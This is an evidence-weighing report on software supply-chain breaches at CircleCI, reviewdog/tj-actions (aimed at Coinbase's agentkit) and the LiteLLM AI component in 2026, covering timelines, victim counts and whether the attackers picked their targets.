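Hückmann also published the IP address from which someone had tried his key, and SC Media (2023) reprinted it. It is not among the eight addresses that CircleCI listed nine days later for customers to look for. The thieves may have used different machines to break into CircleCI and to test what they had stolen. A customer who searched only for CircleCI's eight addresses could have missed a login like the one Hückmann caught.

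### Why so few customers reported intrusions

The small number of reports might mean that the attackers wanted only a few companies. It might also mean that customers replaced their secrets before anyone used them, or that most victims never noticed.

Fast replacement can't be the main explanation, because the thieves had the secrets for thirteen days before CircleCI told customers on 4 January, and for most of that time even the GitHub tokens still worked. Replacement probably did prevent some harm after the warning, but it was slow. An executive at the security company Torq told SC Media that working out who should replace each credential, and then making sure they had all done it, was "a tremendous undertaking", and one company that Gergely spoke to shut down all of its pipelines to replace its secrets. Signing keys took longer still. HashiCorp planned to replace its Linux key on 23 January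 and revoke the old one on 24 April, while InfluxData's *Linux package signing key rotation* (2023) records that the database company finished replacing its key on 26 January. Some customers also couldn't see everything they had stored. In March, Zuber (2023) added in *CircleCI security alert* that secrets left over from renamed or deleted projects might not appear on the website, and that the company had updated its search tool to help find them.

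Poor detection is much harder to rule out. To find an intrusion, a customer had to check the logs from the Christmas holidays for every system that its stolen secrets gave access to, and those logs had to be detailed enough to show one. It then had to connect the intrusion with CircleCI and tell the company. To be counted in the report, it had to do all this within nine days of the disclosure. If only one victim in twenty did so, the four that did would mean there were about eighty victims. That would be similar to the dozens that GitHub counted in 2022, when Consensys did not know it was a victim until GitHub told it.

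Even a company that detects an intrusion may not know which supplier the stolen token came from. On 29 December, the same day that CircleCI's customer raised the alarm, the messaging company Slack discovered that someone had used stolen employee tokens to copy its code from GitHub. Gergely, who reports the theft, treats it as a separate incident, and the shared date is not evidence of a connection. A company can therefore have a confirmed theft around the time of the CircleCI breach and still not belong in CircleCI's count.

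The three explanations would leave different traces in the logs of the systems that the secrets opened:

| Explanation | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| The attackers selected a few victims | Brief tests of many working keys, then long sessions at a few companies, perhaps all in one line of business |
| Customers replaced secrets quickly | Failed logins with cancelled keys, mostly after 4 January |
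| Victims did not notice | Successful logins and copying at companies that had reported nothing |

GitHub and Amazon were in the best position to check how many of the stolen credentials the thieves tried, but neither appears to have published a count. Both helped with the response, and Amazon emailed customers lists of keys that CircleCI's breach might have exposed, though Zuber told customers that an email did not mean anyone had entered their account. Without a count of the credentials tried, "fewer than five" is a minimum number of victims, and we can infer very little from it about whether the attackers chose them.

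### Who was responsible

The strongest reason to think that the CircleCI attackers were selective is their suspected identity. CircleCI's report names no suspect, but a year later, in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *North Korea Threat Landscape Update* (2024), the Microsoft analyst Matthew Kennedy said that Microsoft attributed the breach to Jade Sleet, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency and that the US government calls TraderTraitor. He added that the group had used its access to CircleCI to move into the systems of downstream victims.

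Jade Sleet's other operations favored cryptocurrency targets. Kennedy also attributed to the group a 2023 breach of JumpCloud, which manages companies' logins and devices. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of IT company as part of a supply-chain attack* (2023) records that the intruders went after several JumpCloud customers in the cryptocurrency business. Many of the people the group tried to trick on GitHub in 2023 worked in cryptocurrency, blockchain or online gambling, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on GitHub customers linked to North Korean hackers, Microsoft says*. Such a group would have had little use for most of CircleCI's customers. It could have tested every key it stole, which would explain Hückmann's alert, and then pursued only the few that led to money.

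That account fits the known facts, but it rests on one spoken remark. Microsoft is a credible source, and its analysts may have seen good evidence because it owns GitHub, which worked with CircleCI on the investigation. But Kennedy described none of that evidence and did not name any CircleCI customer the group had broken into. This is the third grade of evidence. A list of the victims would make the account much stronger if most of them were cryptocurrency companies.

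There is good evidence that the attacker in the 2022 campaign selected victims, but the culprit is unknown. GitHub named nobody, Heroku called the attacker "unidentified", and no government or security company appears to have publicly attributed the campaign. One victim, Consensys, makes a cryptocurrency wallet, but this is only weak evidence that Jade Sleet was responsible. The other two victims named here, npm and Heroku, are useful to almost any attacker who wants to reach more companies.

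## The reviewdog and tj-actions chain, 2025: Coinbase first, then everyone

Outsiders have to rely on what GitHub and Microsoft have said about private records to judge whether anyone chose victims in the 2022 and 2023 breaches. A campaign discovered in March 2025 left better evidence. Researchers found code that the attackers had written to run only at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Less than two hours after that code ran, the attackers used the tool that had carried it to attack all of the tool's other users.

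The fullest account is *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* by Gil, Hahami and colleagues, published on 20 March 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On 2 April they added a description of the attack's first steps. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers had confirmed their findings with the maintainers of two of the projects involved.

### Three projects before Coinbase

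The chain began at SpotBugs, an open-source tool that looks for mistakes in Java programs. On 28 November 2024, one of its maintainers was having trouble with a CI job and gave the job their personal access token. The workflow used pull_request_target, a trigger that can give a stranger's code access to secrets. On 6 December, an attacker used a malicious pull request to steal the token. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* dates the break-in to November, but the only November event in the researchers' detailed timeline is the maintainer's change to the workflow.

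The attackers then left no known trace for three months. On 11 March 2025, at 10:50 (all times below are in UTC), they used the token to add their own account to SpotBugs' main repository. Two minutes later, that account started a workflow that collected all the repository's secrets and encrypted them so only the attackers could read them. One of these secrets was the token of someone who worked on both SpotBugs and reviewdog, a collection of code-review tools.

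That evening the attackers used this second token on reviewdog/action-setup, a GitHub Action that several other reviewdog tools load. At 18:42 they pointed its "v1" tag to malicious code, and at 20:31 they changed it back. Any workflow that loaded "v1" between those times ran the malicious code. One of them belonged to tj-actions/changed-files, a popular GitHub Action that lists the files a code change has touched. Its CI ran another tj-actions tool, which loaded reviewdog/action-setup. The malicious code stole the token of the project's bot account, and the attackers could use that token to change the code of tj-actions/changed-files.

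| Date | Where the attackers took a token | Whose token | What it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | A smaller SpotBugs repository | A SpotBugs maintainer's | SpotBugs' main repository |
| 11 March 2025 | SpotBugs' main repository | A reviewdog maintainer's | reviewdog/action-setup |
| 11 March 2025 | The CI of tj-actions/changed-files | The project's bot account's | tj-actions/changed-files |
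| 14 March 2025 | The CI of coinbase/agentkit | The job's own | agentkit, with write access |

The first three stolen credentials were personal access tokens, and the oldest still worked three months after its theft. If the two maintainers had limited their tokens to a single repository, the attackers could not have used them to get from SpotBugs to reviewdog.

Reviewdog automatically invited its contributors to join a team with write access, which had 118 members by StepSecurity's count. Investigators at first suspected that an attacker had made a small contribution and accepted the invitation. On 21 March, the cloud security company Wiz corrected this in *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025), reporting that the attackers had taken over a genuine account. Twelve days later, Gil and colleagues traced the stolen token to SpotBugs.

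### The afternoon of 14 March

Coinbase's link in the chain was agentkit, an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents carry out transactions on a blockchain. One of agentkit's workflows loaded tj-actions/changed-files by its "v39" tag. By 12 March the attackers were preparing an attack on agentkit, and on Friday 14 March they carried it out:

- **15:10**: agentkit's workflow runs a malicious version of tj-actions/changed-files and leaks a token with write access to the repository.
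- **16:37**: A Coinbase maintainer removes the workflow, after a warning from an outside researcher.
- **16:57**: The attackers redirect every tag of tj-actions/changed-files to a different malicious version.

From 16:57, any workflow that loaded the tool by a tag ran code that searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them, lightly encoded, in the job's log. If the repository was public, anyone logged in to GitHub could read them. Varun Sharma (2025) reports in *Harden-Runner detection* that his company, StepSecurity, spotted the attack the same day, when its monitoring product flagged customers' jobs contacting an unexpected address. GitHub took the tool offline at about 14:00 on Saturday and restored a clean copy eight hours later.

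### The evidence that the attackers chose Coinbase

The first sign of the attackers' interest in Coinbase came at 15:28 on 12 March, when one of their accounts started copying the company's public repositories. Within four minutes it had copied onchainkit, agentkit and x402. It then edited only its copy of agentkit, which is stronger evidence than the copying, because thousands of people copy public repositories. About an hour and a half later, the account also copied tj-actions/changed-files, where it practised creating and deleting two tags, including "v39", the tag that agentkit used. A second account copied agentkit twice more on the evening of 13 March.

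The second account's edits led the researchers to a previously unreported malicious commit (a recorded change to the code) in tj-actions/changed-files. Omer Gil of Unit 42 told The Hacker News that this version took only the job's own token and ran only if the repository belonged to Coinbase. Agentkit's log showed that Coinbase's workflow had downloaded and run that commit.

Unlike the earlier cases here, this one has the first grade of evidence, which is attack code that names the victim. The code did nothing unless running at Coinbase, so the attackers chose Coinbase as a victim, and according to the log, the attack reached it.

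Accounts differ on how the malicious version got into agentkit's workflow. Gil and colleagues say in their summary that the attackers moved a tag. If so, other projects that used the same tag may also have run the malicious code without losing anything. The Hacker News describes a pull request from the attackers' copy of agentkit, and Wiz found a log entry connected with a commit whose author impersonated a Coinbase employee. The attackers may have tried more than one route, but all three accounts agree on the target.

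Wiz also identified Coinbase as the target and told the company privately. It credits San Tran with the earliest public hint, on 15 March. The agreement between two research teams is reassuring, but both worked largely from the same limited traces on GitHub. The attackers' accounts had disappeared, and GitHub does not record tag changes in the audit logs of organisations on its free plan.

The attackers' goal at Coinbase is less clear. Gil and colleagues think the attackers probably meant to use agentkit for further break-ins. Other developers build agentkit into programs that handle cryptocurrency, so a malicious release could have reached their users. The attackers had also used the first account to practise with nightly releases in that account's copy of agentkit. Gil strongly suspects they planned to steal cryptocurrency, but the Coinbase version of the code only fetched a token, so it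 doesn't show what they would have done next.

### What Coinbase lost

Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had not damaged agentkit or any other Coinbase asset. Wiz also reports that Coinbase confirmed an unsuccessful attempt. Both statements come through researchers, and a Coinbase spokesperson was not immediately available when Cybersecurity Dive asked for comment.

Coinbase's token was certainly exposed, but nobody has reported that it was misused. Gil and colleagues say that the attackers were unable to use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages, but don't explain why. The most likely reason is that this was the job's temporary token, which expires when the job finishes. The job had permission to change anything in the repository, so code that acted immediately could have done real harm. But the attackers' code apparently just sent the token to the log, and the token may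 have expired before they could retrieve it.

Coinbase's statement is easier to believe than most early denials because agentkit is public and outsiders could check it for a malicious change. The researchers examined the nightly release that the attackers had been practising with and found no sign of tampering. Twilio and npm had to revise their denials, but those concerned private code and data that only the owner and GitHub could inspect.

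For a few days they were also unsure who had deleted the workflow at 16:37, because an attacker with write access might have deleted it to hide the evidence. They emailed the maintainer on 19 March and learned within 47 minutes that the maintainer had deleted it because of a security report.

### When did the attackers settle on Coinbase?

Agentkit's dependence on tj-actions cannot explain the first theft. The attackers stole the SpotBugs token on 6 December, and the agentkit workflow that used tj-actions/changed-files did not exist until 7 March, three months later. They may have been looking for any way into Coinbase all along, but nothing public connects SpotBugs with Coinbase. It seems more likely that they chose Coinbase later, and there are two main accounts of how.

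Gil and colleagues suggest that the attackers may have monitored the projects that used tj-actions/changed-files and waited for a valuable one. The dates fit this well. The attackers did nothing visible for 95 days, then started again less than four days after agentkit adopted the tool. They went from SpotBugs through reviewdog to tj-actions in under ten hours, which looks like a route they had planned in advance.

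The coincidence of dates is weaker evidence than it looks, though. More than 23,000 repositories used the tool, and projects adopt tools like this all the time. If even one project a week that would interest a thief started using it, then one would have done so in the week before the attackers resumed, whatever day that was. The hypothesis also requires the attackers to have been watching the users of a tool they did not yet control, and to have expected that the SpotBugs token would lead to a reviewdog maintainer's token and then to tj-actions. A patient attacker might have worked that out from the projects' public workflows and lists of maintainers, but it is a lot to assume.

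The attackers may instead have gained control of tj-actions first and looked for a target afterwards. They moved reviewdog's tag back at 20:31 on 11 March and began copying Coinbase's repositories 19 hours later, which left plenty of time to search GitHub for well-known companies that used tj-actions. In that case, the three-month gap would have nothing to do with Coinbase. The attackers might have been busy elsewhere or working through a stock of stolen tokens.

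Wiz thinks the attackers may have restored the reviewdog tag to hide what they had done, which implies that they had achieved a narrow goal. That goal was probably the tj-actions token, since they went on to use it in the attack on Coinbase. So they were likely aiming for tj-actions by 11 March. This doesn't show whether they had chosen Coinbase by then, because a tool with thousands of users is useful even to attackers who haven't yet picked a target.

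There is fairly good evidence that the attackers planned the route, but little that Coinbase prompted it. It is more certain that they had chosen Coinbase by 15:28 on 12 March, almost two full days before the attack. GitHub's records of what they did with the SpotBugs token between December and March might settle the remaining questions. For example, if they used it to look through reviewdog's repositories in January, that would suggest they had planned the route long in advance. GitHub gave the token's owner an audit log for 11 March, and on 2 April the researchers were still going through the owner's logs.

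### Why the attack went wide

Until the afternoon of 14 March, the attackers were careful. They used disposable accounts, kept the reviewdog tag redirected for less than two hours, and limited their Coinbase code to Coinbase. Then they redirected every tag of a tool with thousands of users, which someone was bound to notice within hours.

Gil suggested to The Hacker News that the wide attack was a fallback. In his account, the attackers realised that they couldn't use their token to tamper with agentkit and that Coinbase had found them. They feared they would soon lose their access to tj-actions/changed-files as well, so they used it while they still could. He presented this as one hypothesis, but in his email to Cybersecurity Dive he stated as fact that the attackers "decided to perform the widespread attack" after Coinbase's response.

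The main evidence is the twenty-minute gap between 16:37 and 16:57. Agentkit is a public repository, so the attackers could have seen the workflow disappear. They had little left to prepare for an attack on thousands of projects, even in so short a time, because they already controlled the tool and had used similar code at reviewdog three days earlier.

However, Varun Sharma puts the start of the wide attack at around 16:00, more than half an hour before Coinbase removed its workflow. If he is right, the removal cannot have triggered it. Gil and colleagues' timing is probably more accurate, because they give the minute of a recorded change to the tags, while every time in Sharma's list falls on the hour or half-hour. But Sharma also lists his team as having confirmed by 17:00 that most versions were compromised, which would be remarkably fast if the attackers had changed the tags only three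 minutes earlier. Rounding probably explains the discrepancy. The attackers might also have changed some tags earlier than others, though neither account describes this.

Even if Sharma's time is correct, a slightly different version of the fallback explanation is still possible. The token from the 15:10 run would have stopped working when the job ended, so by 16:00 the attackers could have known that their narrow attack had produced nothing, without waiting for Coinbase to respond.

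Alternatively, the attackers may have wanted to hide their interest in Coinbase, but this explains the twenty minutes less well than fear of losing access does. Once every tag was malicious, Coinbase's leaked token would look like one of many, and investigators might well have classed Coinbase as an incidental victim if the earlier commit had stayed hidden. But by 16:57 Coinbase and at least one outside researcher already knew about the malicious code, and the wide attack led several security companies to examine the repository containing the Coinbase commit. Someone had pointed to Coinbase by the next day. The wide attack would therefore have been a poor way to hide, though the attackers may have misjudged this.

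Or the attackers may have wanted the other users' secrets for their own sake. Stiliadis (2025) of the security company Endor Labs argues in *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack* that they probably hoped to tamper with other open-source packages. Many public projects build and publish packages in CI, so their jobs hold publishing tokens. He wrote this before the Coinbase connection was public and had no evidence that anyone had tampered with a package. Gil's explanation could also be right, because it concerns why the attackers acted that afternoon rather than what they hoped to get. Attackers who were about to lose access to one tool would naturally try to collect publishing tokens that could help them compromise another.

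The researchers remained puzzled that such careful attackers had printed the secrets in public logs, where anyone could read them. The attackers had encrypted what they took at SpotBugs, so they knew how to keep stolen data to themselves. Printing to logs does let a thief avoid sending the data to a server that investigators can trace or seize, as they could in the Codecov case. The attackers had already used the method at reviewdog, so they had not improvised it in a panic. On 14 March, however, they applied it to every version at once and did not put the tags back.

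On balance, the theory that the wide attack was a fallback after the failure at Coinbase explains the most with the fewest assumptions. But this motive is inferred from a handful of timestamps, and Gil and colleagues list it among their open questions.

### From 23,000 repositories to 218

Early reports said that the attack had put more than 23,000 repositories at risk, which was the number that used tj-actions/changed-files. Endor Labs then looked for actual leaks and found them in 218, or fewer than one in a hundred. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives the steps in between, for the 22 hours from 16:00 on 14 March:

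| Repositories | Number |
|---|---|
| Used the tool, by the common estimate | Over 23,000 |
| Referred to it during the attack, by Endor Labs' count | 5,416 |
| Ran a workflow that used it in that time | 614 |
| Leaked secrets into their logs | 218 |

The first drop probably comes from how repositories were counted. Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories, belonging to 4,072 organisations, that referred to the tool during the attack, while the larger estimate may include old or abandoned projects.

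The second drop, to 614, is mostly due to lucky timing. A workflow like this typically runs when somebody changes the code, and many projects had no changes to test during the attack, which lasted from Friday afternoon to Saturday afternoon. If the attack had started on a Monday morning and GitHub had taken as long to respond, the number would probably have been much higher.

About a third of the 614 leaked anything. Endor Labs explained that some of the others had pinned the tool to a commit hash, a precaution that would have protected most users, and that others had run their workflows before the attackers changed the tags. Endor Labs started its count at 16:00, so if the tags changed at 16:57, runs in the first 57 minutes were harmless.

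Most of the 218 probably lost nothing of lasting value, because the majority of the leaked secrets were temporary GitHub tokens, which expire within a day. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the impact was "smaller than anticipated". The more serious losses were a few dozen credentials for npm, Amazon's cloud and DockerHub, a site that distributes ready-to-run programs.

Endor Labs presumably counted only public repositories, because outsiders can't read the logs of private ones. Private projects ran the same code, and their secrets went into their logs too, but the attackers would already have needed access to read them. The count also excludes the reviewdog stage on 11 March, which Wiz considered much smaller.

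SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* gives an even larger figure for the potential reach, nearly 160,000. The figure comes from a diagram by Gil and colleagues that starts with the 3,047 repositories that use reviewdog/action-setup directly, then adds their users, those users' users, and so on. It shows how far an attack could have spread through further break-ins, each needing a fresh stolen token. The attackers are known to have followed only one such path, to Coinbase.

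Several reports correctly note that there is no evidence of anyone sending the secrets to a remote server. This offers little reassurance, since the attackers could have read the public logs from any browser. The 218 repositories clearly exposed credentials, but there is almost no evidence about whether thieves later used them, and nobody has published a count of how many were used.

Some of the repositories that referred to the tool were among the most popular on GitHub, but nothing suggests that the attackers treated them differently from the rest. According to Gil, the wide version printed secrets regardless of whose workflow it ran in. Based on the evidence so far, everyone it reached was an incidental victim.

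The official advice on which hours to check for leaks stopped about two hours too early. In *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), CISA told organisations to check whether they had used the tool between 00:00 on 12 March and 12:00 on 15 March. The early start was sensible, because the attackers could already change the tool by then. But GitHub did not take it offline until about 14:00 on the 15th, so a project whose workflow ran at 13:00 that day could have leaked its secrets and found nothing in the period CISA gave.

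### Who did it, and whether there were others

No public account names the attackers. Wiz linked some GitHub identities to the attack and described an attacker who is active in cryptocurrency, speaks French and English, and works hours that suit Europe or Africa. The cryptocurrency activity fits the choice of Coinbase, since an attacker who already knew the field would be more likely to recognise agentkit as valuable than someone scanning a list of company names. It also fits Jade Sleet, the North Korean group that Microsoft blamed for the CircleCI breach, but the rest of the profile does not point to North Korea, and neither research team suggested a connection.

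The attackers' working hours are hard to check from public information. Most of their dated actions fall between 10:50 and 21:04 UTC, which is late morning to about ten at night in Paris. The two exceptions are the theft at SpotBugs, at 02:39, and activity from one of the accounts at 02:08 on 13 March. In New York, both would fall in ordinary evening hours, and the rest between early morning and late afternoon. Based on these few timestamps, the east coast of the United States fits at least as well as Europe. Wiz may have based its profile on a longer history of the identities it found, which would be better data, but it did not publish that history.

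Gil and colleagues also say they do not know whether the attackers went after other organisations in the same way. Finding only Coinbase is weak evidence that there were no other targets, because the researchers found the Coinbase commit by following the attackers' accounts to copies of Coinbase's repositories. A commit written for another company, from an account that nobody has identified, would be very hard to find. The attackers had also tried out at least four other versions of tj-actions/changed-files in their copy of agentkit, but these were gone when the researchers looked for them. They were probably drafts of the Coinbase attack, but their absence shows how easily this kind of evidence can be lost.

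Any other chosen victim was most likely compromised during the 110 minutes when reviewdog's tag was malicious. The attackers were still being careful then, and the tag could have given them tokens from any project that ran reviewdog's tool that evening. They are known to have used only the one from tj-actions. The SpotBugs maintainer was also worried about this and asked the researchers to check other projects the stolen token could access. By 2 April they had found no further damage. Anyone who starts looking now will have much less evidence, because GitHub keeps logs for 90 days by default and most projects' logs from 11 March would have expired around 9 June 2025.

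## LiteLLM, 2026: a shared AI component attacked for what it connects to

In 2026, attackers twice took over LiteLLM, a component of many AI products, and used it to reach anyone who installed it. The tj-actions attackers, by contrast, had used a shared tool to reach one company.

LiteLLM is open-source software from the company BerriAI. According to LiteLLM's documentation, it lets a program call more than 100 language models through a single request format. Some developers install it as a library in their own programs, and others run it as a proxy, a server between a company's programs and its AI providers.

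Suppose Larkfield, the invented maker of dental booking software, uses one provider's model to answer patients' questions, another's to summarise phone calls, and a third, through Amazon's cloud, when either is down. Its programs send every request to a LiteLLM proxy, which translates it into the right provider's format and adds that provider's key. The proxy therefore holds keys for all three providers, and usually a database password. Someone who broke into it could run AI models at Larkfield's expense without attacking any of the providers.

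### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The first takeover, in March 2026, followed a breach of Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security that many CI jobs run automatically. Aqua had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua said an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new credentials during those days.

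On 19 March TeamPCP, a criminal group that also attacked the TanStack libraries that year, used an Aqua service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026) reports that the group also moved 75 of the 76 tags of Trivy's GitHub Action. The group quickly used what it had stolen. Datadog Security Labs found that the group was spreading a worm through npm packages by 20 March. On 23 March it tampered with tools from Checkmarx, another security company, and on 24 March it uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the Python package registry.

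Those versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after one badly disrupted his machine.

The first-hand evidence leaves some doubt that the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, though many accounts state it as fact. StepSecurity found that LiteLLM's security-scanning script used Trivy, and called this a possible way in. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes the compromise came from Trivy, although a maintainer, Ishaan, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the company had "confirmed" this. Three days after the attack, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reported that the incident-response firm Mandiant was still working to confirm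 the source.

There is also some evidence against the Trivy explanation. Proulx sampled LiteLLM's build logs and found the clean version of Trivy. This doesn't rule Trivy out, because the malicious version circulated only briefly and the sample could have missed a build that used it. But he could not confirm the exact path and did not exclude others, such as the theft of a maintainer's credentials by other means.

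Trivy is still the most likely route. The same group attacked both projects within five days, LiteLLM ran Trivy's scanner in the pipeline that published its packages, and the company had little to gain from naming a cause it would later have to retract. But nobody has published a log that shows the token being taken.

### Most of the exposed organisations came from the earlier breach

In August, the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the archive contained 433,909 files, and that Hudson Rock traced 118,829 dumps from CI runners to 2,488 corporate domains. A second company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 organisations in a similar set of files and stressed that these were exposures, not confirmed breaches. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont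 said he had confirmed with several victims that the data was real.

Most of the archive probably came from Trivy and the other tools TeamPCP had already compromised. A reanalysis by SOCRadar, a security company, found that 95 per cent of the affected organisations were in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared. Hudson Rock's co-founder, Alon Gal, attributed the whole archive to the 40 minutes in which LiteLLM was compromised, but the download figures also make that hard to believe. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month in March, or about 88,000 in an average 40 minutes. Even if every one of those had been malicious, most would have had to send back several files each to fill the archive, which is possible because one of the two malicious versions ran each time Python started.

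If SOCRadar is right, LiteLLM added only about 125 organisations to the 2,500. The true number could be higher, because some organisations may have lost secrets through both tools, and an archive of CI data might leave out developers' laptops. Even so, "the LiteLLM breach" is still a misleading name for the whole archive.

The archive names many well-known companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Samsung and Cisco. Being named in stolen data is the weakest grade of evidence that an attacker chose a company, and here even the names are uncertain. One dump contained an email address from the radio company SiriusXM, but the servers it mentioned belonged to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. Many other files had no company email address, domain or server name, so nobody can tell whose passwords they contain. An attacker sorting the archive for valuable victims would have had the same difficulty, and would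 have needed to log in to some systems to find out who owned them.

According to Assured Intelligence (2026), researchers at Wiz found that attackers were testing the secrets stolen in March and exploring the systems those secrets unlocked, in some cases within 24 hours of the theft.

### Mercor and its laboratory customers

The best-known victim was Mercor, a start-up that hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that Mercor confirmed a security breach linked to LiteLLM and described itself as "one of the thousands of companies" affected. Mercor's spokeswoman said the company had moved promptly to contain the breach and that outside experts were investigating. She did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused the data of customers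 or contractors.

Mercor's statement establishes that the breach happened and that the company blames LiteLLM, but not how the attackers got from a malicious package to Mercor's data. If SOCRadar's figures are right, "thousands of companies" is a better description of the whole campaign than of the LiteLLM attack. Mercor might have lost credentials through Trivy as well, or instead, though nothing public shows that it did.

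Even less is known about what the attackers took. Lapsus$, a group known for extortion, claimed responsibility and posted samples. TechCrunch found that they included references to Slack messages and support tickets, and two videos purportedly showing Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. Mercor has not publicly confirmed that the samples are genuine or said what else was lost. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ became involved in a breach that researchers attribute to TeamPCP. One group may have sold or given the credentials to the other, or Lapsus$ may have exaggerated its part.

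| Link in the chain | Who vouches for it | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy gave TeamPCP access to LiteLLM's publishing credentials | LiteLLM, which "believes" it | Likely, no published log |
| Mercor was breached through LiteLLM | Mercor, in statements to the press | Confirmed by the victim, without details |
| The thieves took Slack messages, tickets and videos | Lapsus$, with samples | Claimed by the attackers |
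| TeamPCP passed its access to Lapsus$ | Nobody | A guess |

Meta paused all work with Mercor. Wired's sources said that the pause was indefinite and that other major AI laboratories were also reconsidering their work with the company. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* adds that it was unclear whether the attack had exposed Meta users' data. The laboratories had reason for caution because a supplier of training data knows something about what its customers are teaching their models. The pause shows that Meta thought the risk was serious, but it isn't evidence that Meta had lost anything.

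Mercor was almost certainly an incidental victim of the first theft. The malicious packages collected secrets from whoever installed them, and Sonatype, a company that tracks open-source software, thought their design suggested broad targeting. TeamPCP was able to write code that selected victims, because researchers at Aikido found that in the same campaign it deployed a program that wiped machines if they were in Iran. Nobody has reported similar code that singled out Mercor or AI companies.

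Attackers may have chosen Mercor after the initial compromise, which would make it a case of selective exploitation. Of some 2,500 exposed organisations, it is one of the few whose data an extortion group is known to have advertised, and that takes more effort than testing a key. Its customer list would also have made it attractive, since a company whose biggest clients might leave is likely to pay more. However, there is no public record of how many other victims Lapsus$ tried to extort. If it approached many companies and the others all paid or stayed quiet, Mercor would stand out only because its breach became public.

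### A key that worked for 136 days

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases went through a private repository, the company signed its Docker images, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. In October, an attacker got past all of these precautions.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM committed to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI agents. The team noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Deleting a file normally leaves it in the repository's history, so anyone who looked through old versions could probably still find the key.

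On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used it. The agents on the platform needed a GitHub token to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* recounts from the analysis that LiteLLM gave them a token belonging to an owner of the whole GitHub organisation, so whoever held it controlled every repository. LiteLLM could have given the agents a separate account with few permissions.

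The attacker still could not read the CI secrets directly, because GitHub shows owners the names of stored secrets but not their values. Workflows can use the values, so on 10 and 12 October the attacker added workflows that requested different secrets by name and sent them out. This gave the attacker the tokens of two more engineers, both with maintainer privileges.

Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that engineers could ship daily fixes to customers. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them. On 21 October the attacker, who had three people's tokens, used the owner's to switch off protections on the code and start a release, a second engineer's to approve it, and the third to delete records of the workflows. Requiring two people, though a good defence against one dishonest employee, did little here because GitHub could check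 only that two different accounts had agreed.

The timing suggests that the attacker may have been waiting for such a chance. The release came nine days after the last of the secret-stealing workflows and within days of the rule change, and an owner's token would have let the attacker watch for such changes. But the attacker may have needed those nine days anyway to prepare the malware.

At first, on 21 October, LiteLLM thought that the attacker had entered another internal system, probably through a recently patched flaw, and had found the tokens in that system's logs, where the coding assistant Claude Code had sometimes put them. Two days later LiteLLM warned that some of its early beliefs were inaccurate or incomplete, and it left the old text online as a record. Several news articles from that week still give the earlier explanation.

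### A signed release with someone else's code in it

The altered workflow fetched its source code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built the attacker's code, signed it and published it as version 1.107.0. The attacker didn't need a copy of the signing key, and neither did the attackers who tampered with CCleaner in 2017. A customer who checked the signature on the Docker image would have found it valid. The build records listed the false repository, but a reader would have had to notice the extra hyphen in its name.

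LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and in November moved to a method that does not rely on a stored key. The new method leaves less for a thief to steal, but it would not by itself stop a hijacked pipeline from signing a bad release.

The October release was also better placed than the March ones to reach the installations with the most keys:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
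| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How they got out | Uploaded directly to PyPI | Built and signed by LiteLLM's pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes |
| Attacker | TeamPCP | Unidentified |

Companies typically run the proxy from the official Docker image. In March, that image avoided the malicious packages because it specified exact versions of its components. In October, several of its most general tags, including "latest", pointed to the malicious version. The company says the October attack did not affect enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry.

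The October hours in the table come from Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), which also reports an analysis by the security company Socket. Socket found that the malware took the usual cloud credentials, SSH keys and browser logins, and looked for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor. If it was running beside a LiteLLM proxy, it tried to copy the stored credentials from the proxy's database. Microsoft reported that the package planted files that Python runs at start-up, so a program could set off the theft without using LiteLLM.

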